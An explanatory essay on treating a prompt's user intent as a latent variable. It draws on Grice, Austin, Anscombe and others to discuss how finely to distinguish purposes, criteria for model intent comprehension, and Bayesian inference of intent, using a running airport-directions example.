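# When two prompts express the same goal: user intent as a latent variable

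## What a prompt's intent is and why it has to be inferred

A prompt is the full text that a language model receives from a user, including any earlier turns of the conversation that the model can see. Its intent is what the user is trying to achieve by sending it. People can express the same intent in many ways, and two people who write the same words may want different things. Conversation logs contain the prompts but not the intents, so anyone who claims that two prompts have the same intent is inferring it.

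*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) describes a frustrated traveller who might ask "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?", mention having a plane to catch and ask which route is quickest, or say "Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts?" Read literally, the first is a yes-or-no question, the second includes a reason for the hurry, and the third opens with a complaint. Yet the same directions would satisfy the traveller in every case. The paper's lay summary contrasts these prompts with a question about how crowded Terminal B is. The traveller and the terminal are the same, but directions would not answer this question because its purpose is different.

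The route questions all express the same intent, so any two of them make a same-purpose pair. "How far is Terminal B?" and "How crowded is Terminal B?" would make a contrast pair, because they have similar wording but different intents.

Even this example needs some judgement. Kunievsky and Evans add another wording, "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?", and count it as the same intent. That holds only if flight 718 leaves from Terminal B and the traveller is in a hurry, and neither fact is in the words. The crowding question could also come from the same traveller, still trying to make the same flight and worried about queues. The two questions differ as immediate requests, but the aim behind them may be the same. Whether they count as the same intent depends on the grain, meaning how finely one tells purposes apart.

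### What a user means by a prompt

Philosophers of language had a detailed account of what it is to mean something by an utterance long before anyone typed at a chatbot. The usual starting point is a twelve-page article by the Oxford philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, set out to explain what a particular speaker means on a particular occasion, which may differ from what the words normally mean. The explanation rests on the speaker's intentions. The teaching handout *Grice on Meaning* separates three of them for the case where the speaker wants to be believed. Adapted to a request, they run as follows:

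1. The speaker intends the audience to do something.
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise intention 1.
3. The speaker intends that recognition to be what gets the audience to do it.

A traveller who writes "Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts?" wants the reader to give a quicker route. The traveller also wants the reader to recognize this wish, and expects the reader to give the route because of that recognition.

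Grice added the later conditions to exclude cases that the earlier ones allowed. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to form a belief, but does not mean anything by the handkerchief, because the detective is not supposed to notice the intention. A host might throw a pound note out of the window to get a greedy visitor to leave the room. The visitor would leave regardless of what he thought the host wanted, so again the host has not meant anything. If the host points at the door instead, the visitor has to understand what the host wants for the gesture to work. Most prompts are like pointing at the door. Pressing a button marked "Directions" is closer to throwing the pound note, since the map opens whether or not anything has worked out what the traveller wants.

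Grice's analysis of human conversation can apply even when the audience is a program. Its conditions concern the speaker, who needs to assume only that there is some chance that the audience's recognition of the intention will help produce the intended effect. A user can meet these conditions even if no one has settled whether a language model recognises intentions in the way a person does.

A more serious problem with the analysis, raised by the philosopher John Searle, is that a hearer may recognise what a speaker wants and still refuse. In *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), Bach and Harnish accept the objection and make recognition itself the intended effect. On their account, a communicative intention is fulfilled simply by being recognised. A request succeeds as communication once the hearer sees that the speaker wants something done and wants the hearer to do it for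 that reason, whether or not the hearer does it. So if a model replies that it has no map of the airport, the traveller has communicated the request successfully even though it goes unmet. Likewise, a refusal is not evidence that the model misunderstood the request.

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, distinguished three acts that a person performs with one utterance. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as ordering, warning or asking. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it. In Austin's example, a man who says "Shoot her!" performs the illocutionary act of urging or ordering the hearer to shoot. If heaims to persuade the hearer and succeeds, persuading the hearer is the perlocutionary act. According to the Stanford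 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), the distinction is now close to canonical.

The traveller's complaint about Terminal B divides in the same way. The locution is a remark that the terminal is far away and a question about shortcuts. The illocution is a request for a faster route. By making the request, the traveller gets directions and may reach the gate. Austin also allowed for unintended effects, such as a reply that opens with soothing words about missed flights when the traveller wasn't seeking them.

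Austin also noticed that one can understand the locution fully and still not know the illocution. "It is going to charge" may be a warning or just a description. Chatbot users produce extreme versions of this when they paste in code or a song lyric with no instruction. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. About 98% were directives, meaning attempts to get the system to do or answer something. Among the prompts that requested a task, the share that only implied the requested action rose from 37.1% in 2023 to 52.0% in 2025. Part of this comes from follow-up messages such as "Try again", but the share also rose in opening messages alone, from about 32% to about 45%.

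Šekrst and Karlić interpret the change as users learning how much the system can fill in. That is plausible, but their data can't distinguish this from a change in who was using ChatGPT, and the data include only conversations that people chose to share. Either way, by 2025 about half of these task prompts left the reader to infer the requested action.

### Communicative intention and further purpose

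The communicative intention is the part of the intent that the user wants the reader to recognise from the words. People usually also have a further purpose, an aim that the request serves and that the user need not want recognised. Grice kept the two strictly apart. If a speaker gives a man information to get him to act, the action is not part of what the speaker meant, because only the "primary intention" counts towards meaning.

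Suppose two people send the same words, "What is the quickest way to Terminal B?" One is late for a flight, and the other is following a former partner who is about to board one. Both want directions and want the reader to recognize that, so their communicative intentions match, but their further purposes differ greatly. An airport employee who directs them both has understood both requests. Whether the two prompts share an intent depends on whether "intent" includes the further purpose, and rereading the prompts will not settle this because their wording is identical.

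The pursuer needs to keep the further purpose hidden. Bach and Harnish discuss covert acts that succeed only if the hearer doesn't recognise the speaker's intention, or at least doesn't realise that the speaker meant to show it. The speaker wants to preserve deniability. For example, "Are you doing anything tonight?" can be an invitation if the hearer says no and just a question if the hearer says yes.

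Most further purposes are more innocent than that, and the user just does not mention them. *OOPrompt* (2026), a paper on turning users' intents into structured objects they can edit, gives the example of a parent who asks for a short story without saying that it is for a child's bedtime. The parent would probably get a better story by mentioning the bedtime.

A user's communicative intention goes beyond what they spell out and includes hints they mean to be taken. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, built pairs of messages that end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message the sender has just admitted to being proud of the birdhouse and wants praise, while in the other the sender has asked for bluntness about its flaws and wants criticism. Kwon also wrote versions in which the sender never states the wish and mentions only that the object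 is a birthday present for a parent or that it is going into a portfolio.

This is a good reason to define a prompt as all the text the model can see, including earlier turns, rather than only the last sentence. It also shows that the bedtime story could be classified either way, depending on what else the parent wrote. If the parent has just written that a four-year-old will not settle, that remark is a hint. Without it, bedtime remains a further purpose, though it still affects which story would be good.

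### From purpose to wording to answer

In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that affects what researchers observe but has to be inferred because they cannot observe it directly. Psychologists, for example, suppose that extraversion affects how a person answers many survey questions, and they infer the trait from the answers. Kunievsky and Evans treat intent as the latent variable behind every prompt. A person chooses words to suit a purpose, and the model produces an answer from those words and what it learned in training. A researcher can see the words and the answer but not the purpose, which affects the answer only through what reaches the model.

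Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, works out one consequence. In Peng's example a user asks for a competitive analysis of a product and does not mention that the customers are large companies. The model returns a polished analysis of the consumer market. Write *v* for the missing detail, *P* for the prompt, *M* for what the model learned in training and *g* for any procedure that turns these into an answer. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

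$$I(v;\, g(P,M)) \le I(v;\, P,M),$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer cannot carry more information about the detail than the prompt and the training already did. If they carried next to none, neither will the answer, except by a lucky guess.

Peng calls this a theorem of irreversible intent loss. The name is too grand for the result, which depends almost entirely on the assumption that *P* and *M* reveal almost nothing about *v*. The result is still useful because it shows why even a very good model may not always know what people want. A stronger model may guess better what most users would want, but the type of customer is specific to this user. The result does not apply when the model gets more information, for instance from stored memory or a follow-up question.

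Peng cites a companion experiment that removed one component of a request at a time, such as the audience or the tone, and checked whether models restored the intended content. It classed 31.5% of 2,520 combinations of component, model and language as recoverable from general knowledge and the other 68.5% as private to the user. These shares depend on the requests the experimenters wrote, so they are not an estimate for ordinary users.

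In the remaining cases, the wording still may not reveal the purpose, because several purposes can produce the same wording. Bach and Harnish give the sentence "I'm going to pay you back for that", which may be a promise or a threat. If two purposes lead people to write the same things in the same circumstances, no amount of such text will distinguish them. Where circumstances differ, readers can use them. Grice's example is a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire and plainly does not want a bicycle pump. The word alone could mean either kind, so the listener relies on the fire and on some knowledge of what people want at fires. Research on how people understand one another's physical actions starts from a similar assumption. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) describes the inference as drawing on both the movement an observer sees and the observer's prior expectations,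 though how much each contributes is disputed. For prompts, Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine the wording with prior expectations.

Kunievsky and Evans point out that a prompt's tone and word choice also vary with the writer's personality, mood and communication habits, even when the goal stays the same. Training text contains many correlations between wording and these factors, so a model may change its answer because the wording is typical of a certain sort of person.

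Starting from the answer is no easier. A sensible reply to the traveller might mean that the model tracked the goal, or only that the question closely resembled examples from training. For this reason, Kunievsky and Evans call successful responses "observationally ambiguous" and compare answers across many prompts instead of grading one.

Users may also lack a fixed goal when they start writing. Peng assumes they have one, as an explicit modelling commitment, and this is often fair; the traveller knows where the gate is. But Kunievsky and Evans note that users frequently struggle to say what they need and revise their requests several times. Grice had already described a similar problem: a philosopher who is asked what an obscure passage in their work meant decides on the answer more than remembers it. Someone who types "make this better" over a draft letter may be in the same position. Asking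 the writer is usually the best evidence available, but the question can lead them to form a purpose they didn't have when they wrote.

### Where people rely on the judgement

Four kinds of work depend on deciding that prompts share a purpose, and they do not all need the same thing from the decision.

The most direct case is a test of robustness to wording, in which a tester rewords a prompt, compares the answers and counts a difference as a fault in the model. This is fair only if the rewording keeps the purpose the same. If the tester replaces the question about Terminal B with the one about flight 718, a different answer may be correct. For most of these tests the communicative intention is enough, because the tester wants to know whether the model gives the same help to the same request.

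The same comparison can check whether a model gives worse answers to some groups of people because of their dialect or fluency in English. It can be hard to judge whether two such prompts express the same goal. A second-language speaker's halting sentence may make exactly the request a fluent speaker would make, or the writer may also want a reply in simple English. In the second case, treating the prompts as equivalent overlooks something the writer wanted.

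Judging risky requests depends much more on the user's further purpose, for which there is the least evidence. The late traveller and the pursuer sent the same words. Without other information, a policy has to treat them alike, so it either helps the pursuer or fails the traveller. More context may distinguish them, but a person with something to hide has an incentive to supply misleading context.

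People also want to count what language models are used for, so they sort logged prompts into categories and treat everything in a category as having one purpose. The result depends heavily on the categories. Šekrst and Karlić found that about 98% of prompts are directives. This is a sound answer to their question about speech acts, but it gives almost no information about what the users were trying to get done. A category for fiction requests would be more informative, but it would still group the parent who wants a bedtime story with a novelist who is stuck on a chapter.

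## Choosing how finely to distinguish purposes

A parent who wants a bedtime story and a novelist stuck on a chapter both ask for fiction, but only the parent is trying to get a child to sleep. Their prompts share a goal if the parent's goal is described as "get some fiction written", but not if it is described as "settle a four-year-old". Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone comparing the prompts must first choose how specifically to describe the goals.

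### One act, many descriptions

Philosophers of action met this problem when trying to explain what makes an act intentional. In the usual example, from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man pumps drinking water by hand into a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the water will kill the people who live there. The man is moving his arm, pumping, refilling the supply and poisoning the household, all at once. Asking "why?" repeatedly puts these descriptions in order, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is refilling the supply. If he is in on the plot, he is refilling the supply to poison the household. Later answers concern the future, such as what he hopes to gain from the deaths.

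Anscombe answered that there is one action, and that each description in the series gives an intention of the action as previously described. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, points out that one can then credit the man with a single intention or with several, one for each description.

Asking why someone wrote a prompt produces the same kind of series. A traveller might ask about Terminal B to get directions, want directions to reach the gate before it closes, and want to reach the gate to be at a sister's wedding. Each of these purposes truly describes what the traveller wanted. Anscombe thought that such "why" questions run out once people have said what is desirable about the thing they want. By then, very different prompts may have the same answer. A request for directions and a request for a birthday poem could both end at "it would make my sister happy".

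Not everything people knowingly bring about belongs in the series. Suppose the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this answer wouldn't make the poisoning intentional, although she also asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. If this man works one pump and a willing poisoner works another, they have the same purpose under the description "refilling the supply" and different purposes under "poisoning the household". Whether the late traveller and the pursuer, who sent identical questions about Terminal B, have the same purpose also depends on the description.

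Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe that such cases contain only one action. In an example from a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He considers these four descriptions of one action, and his reason applies to the action only under some of them. Wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

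In *Action and Crime* (1994), Alvin Goldman counts several acts where others count one. He imagines that Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, since Dolly had nothing to do with it. If the two acts were identical, whatever was true of one would be true of the other, so Goldman concludes that they are different. Critics complain that this gives people far too many acts to perform, and that a man who tenderly kisses a woman on the cheek has kissed her only once. Goldman agrees that there is only one kissing, but says there is also one kissing-tenderly and one kissing-on-the-cheek, which are acts of other types. Defenders of the one-action view can also answer the piano argument. A causal claim may sound strange because of how it describes the act and still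 be true, as *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) suggests for a similar case.

The dispute between Davidson and Goldman makes less practical difference to counting intents than it suggests. On Davidson's view, sending a prompt is one act. If one annotator records "get a route" and another records "catch a flight", they have described the same act. Both may be right, and they may differ only in how finely they describe it. On Goldman's view, the traveller has performed several acts, so it is natural to give the prompt a list of intents. Two prompts can then share some intents but not others. Almost any two prompts will share at least one, if only "get an answer from a chatbot", so one still has to say which intent matters.

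Jennifer Hornsby offers a convenient compromise. When Mary turns on a light by flipping a switch, she performs one action but does two different things: she flips the switch and she turns on the light. One can record prompts the same way, listing for each prompt the several things the user was doing by sending it. Two users can share any of these.

Goldman's argument also helps to separate a purpose from its wording. In another of his examples, John has been quarrelling with his wife and answers the phone with a very loud "hello". The quarrel explains the loudness but not the greeting, because he would have said "hello" anyway. Likewise, a bad morning explains why a traveller types in capitals, but the traveller would have asked for the route anyway because of the flight.

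A description of a purpose can become more specific in two ways: by moving along the series of "why?" questions, from getting a route to catching a flight, or by adding detail to the request, as in "get a route without stairs". Goldman's theory of action also separates these. Turning on a light adds a consequence to flipping a switch, whereas going for a run at a certain speed only describes the run more fully. Deciding how finely to distinguish purposes therefore requires choosing both how far along the series to go and how much detail to keep.

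Leaving this choice to raters' instincts would be risky. In experiments on how people count actions, Ulatowski found that the count depended on whether the outcomes were morally good or bad. If this effect carries over from actions to prompts, raters without instructions would divide harmful-looking requests differently from harmless ones.

### Three tests, and where each one fails

Even after choosing a description, one needs a way to decide whether two prompts both fit it. One option is to compare the changes that the users want to bring about. Giulianelli (2022), in *Towards Pragmatic Production Strategies for Natural Language Generation Tasks*, defines a speaker's communicative goal as a function from the current state of the world to an intended one:

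$$G_s : W \to W, \qquad w \mapsto w^*$$

Here *w* is the current world and *w*\* is the world speaker *s* aims for. If the speaker asks for directions, *w*\* is a world in which the speaker knows the way. The audience works out its own change, $D_a$, and communication succeeds when $D_a(w) \approx G_s(w)$.

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask for the quickest way to Terminal B. Giulianelli includes the speaker in the state of the world, so Ana wants a world in which she knows the way, while Ben wants one in which he does. Taken literally, this means that no two people ever have the same goal. We can avoid this result by describing the state more loosely, as one in which "the person asking knows the way". Giulianelli allows for this kind of choice. For example, a teacher who asks "Are you sure this is the right answer?" may want both to correct a student and to encourage them, and we can define states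 of the world to include the student's feelings as well as their beliefs.

But whoever chooses what goes into the state also chooses how finely to distinguish purposes. The late traveller and the pursuer want the same change if the state includes only what the person asking knows, but different changes if it includes who meets whom at the gate. Giulianelli's definition is still a good format for writing down a purpose, because the writer has to say what would be different afterwards.

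The satisfaction test instead treats two prompts as having the same purpose if exactly the same responses would satisfy both users. Davidson noted that any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy someone who wants to turn on a light, not just one particular flip of the switch at one particular moment. Similarly, a traveller would accept many different sets of directions. If $S(p)$ is the set of all responses that would satisfy the person who sent prompt *p*, then *p* and *q* have the same purpose when $S(p) = S(q)$.

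This comparison has to keep circumstances fixed. If Ben is in the car park, directions from Ana's gate are no use to him, even if he wants the same thing she does. To compare what they want, we ask whether he would accept the same directions if he were standing where Ana is.

Two purposes can also differ when the two sets overlap. Peet (2023), in *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context*, describes two robbers planning a job together. One wants to rob any of Fat Tony's businesses and the other wants to rob any local bank. Fat Tony owns exactly one local bank. Robbing it would suit them both, but they do not jointly intend to rob it until they have talked it over. Similarly, a route by ramp would satisfy both Ana and a traveller who uses a wheelchair, but their purposes differ because a route with stairs would satisfy only Ana.

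The satisfaction test can also merge prompts that it should keep apart. Suppose one person asks for the capital of France, another asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and both insist on a one-word answer. The same one-word answer, "Paris", satisfies both, so the test treats the prompts as equivalent even though the two people want to know different things. Allowing longer answers would separate these prompts, but it would not separate the late traveller from the pursuer, because the same directions satisfy both. The test is therefore suitable for comparing requests but not the aims behind them.

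One way to compare users' aims is to ask what would make each user withdraw or change the request. This test comes from Anscombe's condition on acting "in order that" something should happen, which is that a person can't do one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that it won't work. If both users learned that flight 718 had left, the late traveller would drop the request, but the pursuer, whose former partner is on a different flight, would still want the route. If they learned instead that the former partner had gone home, only the pursuer would drop it. The test also distinguishes the two men at the pumps. If someone cleaned the water, the poisoner would have no reason to go on, but the man doing his job would keep pumping.

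However, the counterfactual test makes every user unique if we allow any counterfactual. For example, Ana would drop her request if the shuttle cost ten dollars, but Ben would pay. The test works better for checking one proposed purpose at a time, such as by asking whether a user would still make the request if they had no flight to catch.

### When a model's answers define sameness

Kunievsky and Evans need a criterion that they can use to test a model, so they look at the distribution of its answers. Let $\tau(p)$ be the true intent of prompt *p*, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ be the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to it. They count a model as understanding intent if it meets two conditions for every pair of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$:

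- **Consistency:** when the two prompts have the same intent, the model gives them the same distribution of answers.
- **Sensitivity:** when their intents differ, the distributions differ too.

These conditions do not determine when two intents are the same. In a remark on the definition, Kunievsky and Evans propose that an intent is what the user wants the model to say, understood as an expected distribution over exact responses. Two prompts then have the same intent if the model reliably produces the same distribution of outputs for both.

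In a deliberately odd example, Kunievsky and Evans count two prompts as one intent because both call for a 50/50 split between "1" and "0". One prompt asks how a fair coin will land, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The other says that someone has drawn a number between −1 and 1 and asks whether it is positive, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The coin lands heads half the time, and the number is positive half the time if every number in the range is equally likely.

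Whether two prompts with the same ideal distribution share a purpose depends on why the users asked. If both users wanted a random digit to decide who pays for lunch, either prompt would do and the purpose is the same. If they wanted predictions, the purposes differ. The coin may land heads while the number is negative, so the correct answers can differ. The counterfactual test also separates these purposes, since learning that the coin is weighted would matter to only one of the users.

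The sensitivity condition makes it hard to avoid the odd result that two questions can share an intent merely because their correct answers match. Suppose one user asks whether 7 is prime, another asks whether 11 is prime, and both want only "yes" or "no". A perfect model always answers "yes" to both. If the questions have different intents, the perfect model violates the condition. To keep the condition, we have to treat the two questions as having the same intent.

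A worse problem arises if the model whose outputs define sameness is also the model under test. In that case, $\tau(p_i) = \tau(p_j)$ means that $\pi(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$. Consistency requires matching answers to prompts with the same intent, and sensitivity requires different answers to prompts with different intents, so every model satisfies both by definition. A model that answers "1" to everything passes because every prompt then has the same intent. A model that changes its answer with every comma also passes because each version of the prompt then has its own intent. Defining intent by the distribution the user wants, instead of the one the model produces, avoids this circularity but requires finding out what the user wants.

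Kunievsky and Evans handle this with a relaxed definition, in which an outside evaluator supplies a fixed function $\tilde{\tau}$ that assigns each prompt an intent and a function *V* that assigns each response a value. The two conditions apply to $\pi_V$, the distribution of these values, so a model can switch between "three" and "3" without penalty if *V* gives them the same value. A model that answers "1" to everything fails if the evaluator assigns any two prompts different intents.

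The evaluator avoids the circularity only by taking over the judgement, including how finely to distinguish purposes. That choice also has to suit *V*, which must keep the differences that matter to the labels and discard the rest. Suppose the evaluator gives "quickest route" and "quickest route without stairs" different labels, but *V* records only whether a response contains a route. A model that handles both requests perfectly will then look insensitive to intent. If *V* also records the number of words, the same model may look inconsistent because of trivial differences in length.

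Exact equality is too much to expect from free text, so Kunievsky and Evans also add a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. They choose a distance *d* between distributions and require

$$d\big(\pi_V(\cdot \mid p_i),\, \pi_V(\cdot \mid p_j)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

when two prompts have the same label, and a distance greater than $\varepsilon$ when they have different labels. One possible distance is total variation, which for answers of "1" or "0" is just the difference between the two probabilities of "1". If a model answers "1" to the coin prompt 50% of the time and to the number prompt 54% of the time, the distance is 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, that is close enough.

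### Why "close enough" does not produce labels

Sorting prompts under labels creates an equivalence relation. Every prompt has the same label as itself, and if *p* has the same label as *q*, then *q* has the same label as *p*. The relation is also transitive, meaning that if *p* has the same label as *q* and *q* has the same label as *r*, then *p* has the same label as *r*. Closeness is not transitive, because *p* can be close to *q* and *q* close to *r* without *p* being close to *r*.

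Suppose the model answers "1" to a third prompt 58% of the time. That rate is 0.04 from the number prompt's rate and 0.08 from the coin prompt's. With a tolerance of 0.05, prompts with different labels must be more than 0.05 apart, so the number prompt must have the same label as both the coin prompt and the third prompt. All three must then share a label, but the coin prompt and the third prompt are too far apart to share one, so no choice of labels would let this model pass. A model can pass only if its answers fall into clusters, with every pair inside a cluster within the tolerance and every pair from different clusters outside it.

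The same thing can happen when people judge wordings by eye:

1. What's the quickest way to Terminal B?
2. What's the best way to get to Terminal B?
3. What's the easiest way to get to Terminal B?
4. What's the easiest way to get to Terminal B with heavy bags?
5. Can I get help taking heavy bags to Terminal B?
6. Who can take my bags to Terminal B?

The series begins with a request for directions and ends with a request for a porter. Walking directions would satisfy the person who sent the first prompt but be useless to the person who sent the last. Yet a reviewer who sees only neighbouring pairs could reasonably judge that each pair has the same purpose. For someone in a hurry, the best way is the quickest, and heavy bags are a common reason for wanting an easy route.

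A tester can limit this drift by comparing each rewording with the original, or with a written statement of the purpose, instead of with the previous version. Two rewordings may still differ from the original in opposite directions, so if each is within 0.05 of it, they can be up to 0.10 apart. Limiting each to 0.025 guarantees that no two are more than 0.05 apart. Human judgements do not come with distances like these, but two rewordings that each barely match the original may likewise not match each other.

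Setting the tolerance to zero, so that the prompts must have identical content, would remove the problem with labels because identity is transitive. But people often do not have one exact content in mind. The philosopher Ray Buchanan made this point in 2010 with a case that Peet also discusses. Two students, Chet and Tim, are preparing for a party, and Chet says, "Every beer is in the bucket." Chet obviously does not mean every beer in the world. He could mean every beer they bought at the shop, every beer for the guests or every bottled beer for the party. He has given Tim no way to choose among these and would not care which one Tim chose.

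Buchanan's argument needs two assumptions: it is irrational to intend something if it would be irrational to believe one will succeed, and people cannot intend something while being indifferent to whether they do it. Chet cannot reasonably expect Tim to pick out one exact version, and he is indifferent among several. So there is no single version that he intends Tim to recover, yet Tim understands him perfectly well.

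Philosophers disagree about what Chet meant. Buchanan proposes that Chet meant a type of proposition, something like a template with limits on how Tim may fill it in. Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, replies that Chet meant all the acceptable versions and that Tim understands him by grasping at least one. Peet prefers to say that Chet had a cluster of partial intentions. On all three accounts, understanding someone does not require recovering one exact content. Giulianelli's condition for success also requires only an approximate match.

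The traveller's "quickest way" is just as loose. It could mean quickest on foot, quickest including the shuttle or quickest with one suitcase, and the traveller might be happy with any of these. Another traveller using the same words might accept a slightly different range. Airport staff can help both without working out exactly where either range ends, because a helpful answer only has to fall within the range. But someone sorting the prompts under labels has to decide whether the two ranges count as the same purpose. Hodgson concedes that the set of acceptable versions may itself have vague edges, in which case there may be no fact about whether two such sets are exactly equal. The labeller then has to draw a line that the users never drew, and some prompts on opposite sides of it will be very similar.

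### Six prompts at three grains

The table sorts six airport prompts, with an assumed sender and reason for each. A reader of real logs would not know either. "Exact request" includes the conditions that matter to the user, "kind of help" leaves them out, and "aim" goes one step beyond the request in the series of "why?" questions.

| Prompt | Sender | Exact request | Kind of help | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
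| What is the quickest way to Terminal B? | Late traveller | Quickest route | Directions | Catch a flight |
| Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts? | Late traveller | Quickest route | Directions | Catch a flight |
| What is the quickest way to Terminal B without stairs? | Late traveller who uses a wheelchair | Quickest step-free route | Directions | Catch a flight |
| How crowded is Terminal B? | Late traveller worried about queues | Current crowding | Crowd information | Catch a flight |
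| What is the quickest way to Terminal B? | Pursuer | Quickest route | Directions | Reach a former partner |
| How crowded is Terminal B? | Café manager | Current crowding | Crowd information | Decide how many staff to send |

Ignoring the conditions on a request can only merge groups. For example, the request for a step-free route joins the other requests for directions. Grouping prompts by aim instead of by request can both merge groups and split them. The late travellers who asked about the route and about the crowds now share a group, but the late traveller and the pursuer who sent identical words do not. Two prompts that match at one grain may therefore differ at a finer or coarser one, so a label such as "same intent" is of little use unless the grain is recorded with it.

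A test of robustness to wording should usually distinguish purposes by the exact request. A tester can replace the opening question with the one about shortcuts and expect equally useful directions, but replacing it with the question about a route without stairs would change the request. The satisfaction test suits this use. It cannot detect the pursuer, but that doesn't matter here because the model receives the same words either way.

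Comparisons between groups of users also need the exact request. If a second-language speaker wants a reply in simple English, that counts as a condition on the request, like wanting to avoid stairs.

How finely to distinguish purposes when counting what a model is used for depends on what people plan to do with the count. An airport deciding whether to put up more signs needs to know how many people ask for directions, so it can sort prompts by the kind of help requested. If it is deciding whether to send staff to help late passengers, it needs to sort them by the user's aim, because one of the late travellers asked only about crowds and wouldn't be identified as late by the kind of help requested.

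Judging risky requests also requires knowing the user's aim. The counterfactual test is the most useful here because it can distinguish the pursuer from the late traveller, if whoever applies it knows enough about each of them.

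## Inferring the purpose from wording and context

Someone reading a prompt rarely knows who sent it or why. They have the words and usually some idea of the circumstances, such as that the chatbot serves an airport. With Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, they can combine the two. If *i* is an intent, *p* is the prompt and *c* is the context, meaning whatever the reader knows besides the prompt, then

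$$\Pr(i \mid p, c) = \frac{\Pr(p \mid i, c)\,\Pr(i \mid c)}{\sum_j \Pr(p \mid j, c)\,\Pr(j \mid c)}$$

In words, the probability of an intent given a prompt and its context is proportional to how likely someone with that intent would be to write the prompt, times how common the intent is in that context. The parts have standard names:

- $\Pr(i \mid c)$ is the **prior**, or how common the intent is in this context before anyone reads the prompt.
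- $\Pr(p \mid i, c)$ is the **likelihood**, or how probable it is that someone with this intent would write this prompt.
- $\Pr(i \mid p, c)$ is the **posterior**, or how probable the intent is once the reader has seen the prompt.

The sum underneath runs over every intent *j* that the reader is considering. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

### A worked example

Suppose an airport chatbot receives "Any shortcut to Terminal B?" and the reader considers three reasons the user might want one. The priors and likelihoods below are invented.

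| Reason for wanting a shortcut | Prior | Likelihood of the question | Posterior | Likelihood of adding "I'm on crutches" | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a flight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Walking less because of an injury | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Meeting someone | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.14, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.18. Dividing each product by 0.18 gives the first set of posteriors. Injured people are the most likely to ask for a shortcut, but seven times as many people are catching flights, so catching a flight is still the best guess.

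If the user adds "I'm on crutches", the reader can treat those posteriors as the new priors and repeat the calculation. The probability that the injury is the main concern rises from 0.17 to 0.92. It stays below 1 because a few people who are mainly worried about a flight would also mention their crutches.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. In reality, far fewer than 20% of hurried travellers would type exactly these words, but dividing all three likelihoods by a thousand would not change the posteriors.

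Context affects the inference by changing the priors. If the same question came from a screen in the arrivals hall, the priors might be 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. With the same likelihoods, meeting someone would become the best guess, with a probability of 0.44. Kunievsky and Evans imagine a world in which phrasing reveals intent perfectly. Only one purpose would then have a likelihood above zero, so the reader could ignore the priors.

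The answer also depends on which purposes are on the list. They must not overlap, so a traveller on crutches who also has a flight to catch goes under whichever reason mainly explains the wish for a shortcut. A purpose missing from the list gets no probability, however well it would explain the words. The list also determines how finely purposes are distinguished. For example, "meeting someone" covers both a woman collecting her brother and the pursuer looking for a former partner.

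A posterior of 0.78 doesn't settle how to reply, which also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody has counted how many injured travellers would type "Any shortcut to Terminal B?", so researchers who need such figures usually derive them by assuming that people choose what to do or say fairly sensibly, given what they want.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied this assumption to movement. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will reach it. An observer can run the same calculation for each possible goal and ask which one best explains the actions. Baker and colleagues assume that a person with goal *i* takes action *a* with probability

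$$\Pr(a \mid i, c) \propto e^{\beta V_i(a)}$$

where $V_i(a)$ is higher when the action leaves a cheaper route to the goal, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the best action. Suppose that one first step leads to a route costing 10 units and another to a route costing 12. With $\beta = 1$, people choose the cheaper route about seven times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, they choose it less than three times as often.

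In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a solid wall blocked the way, and the same path around it made sense for both A and B. People rated A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall. In other mazes, the wall had a gap. If the dot went around the wall anyway, people rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

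The predictions of the best version of inverse planning had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule that picks whichever goal the last move points towards reached 0.96. When another 16 people judged in retrospect what the dot's goal had been earlier on, the correlations were 0.95 for inverse planning and 0.91 for the rule. The goal is easy to infer from most paths, so almost any sensible rule will score well on them.

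The better evidence comes from the few cases where the two accounts make different predictions. In some of these, the dot had gone round a wall with a gap, and its latest step pointed equally towards A and B. The crude rule gives the two goals nearly the same rating, but people remembered the detour and rated A almost twice as likely as B.

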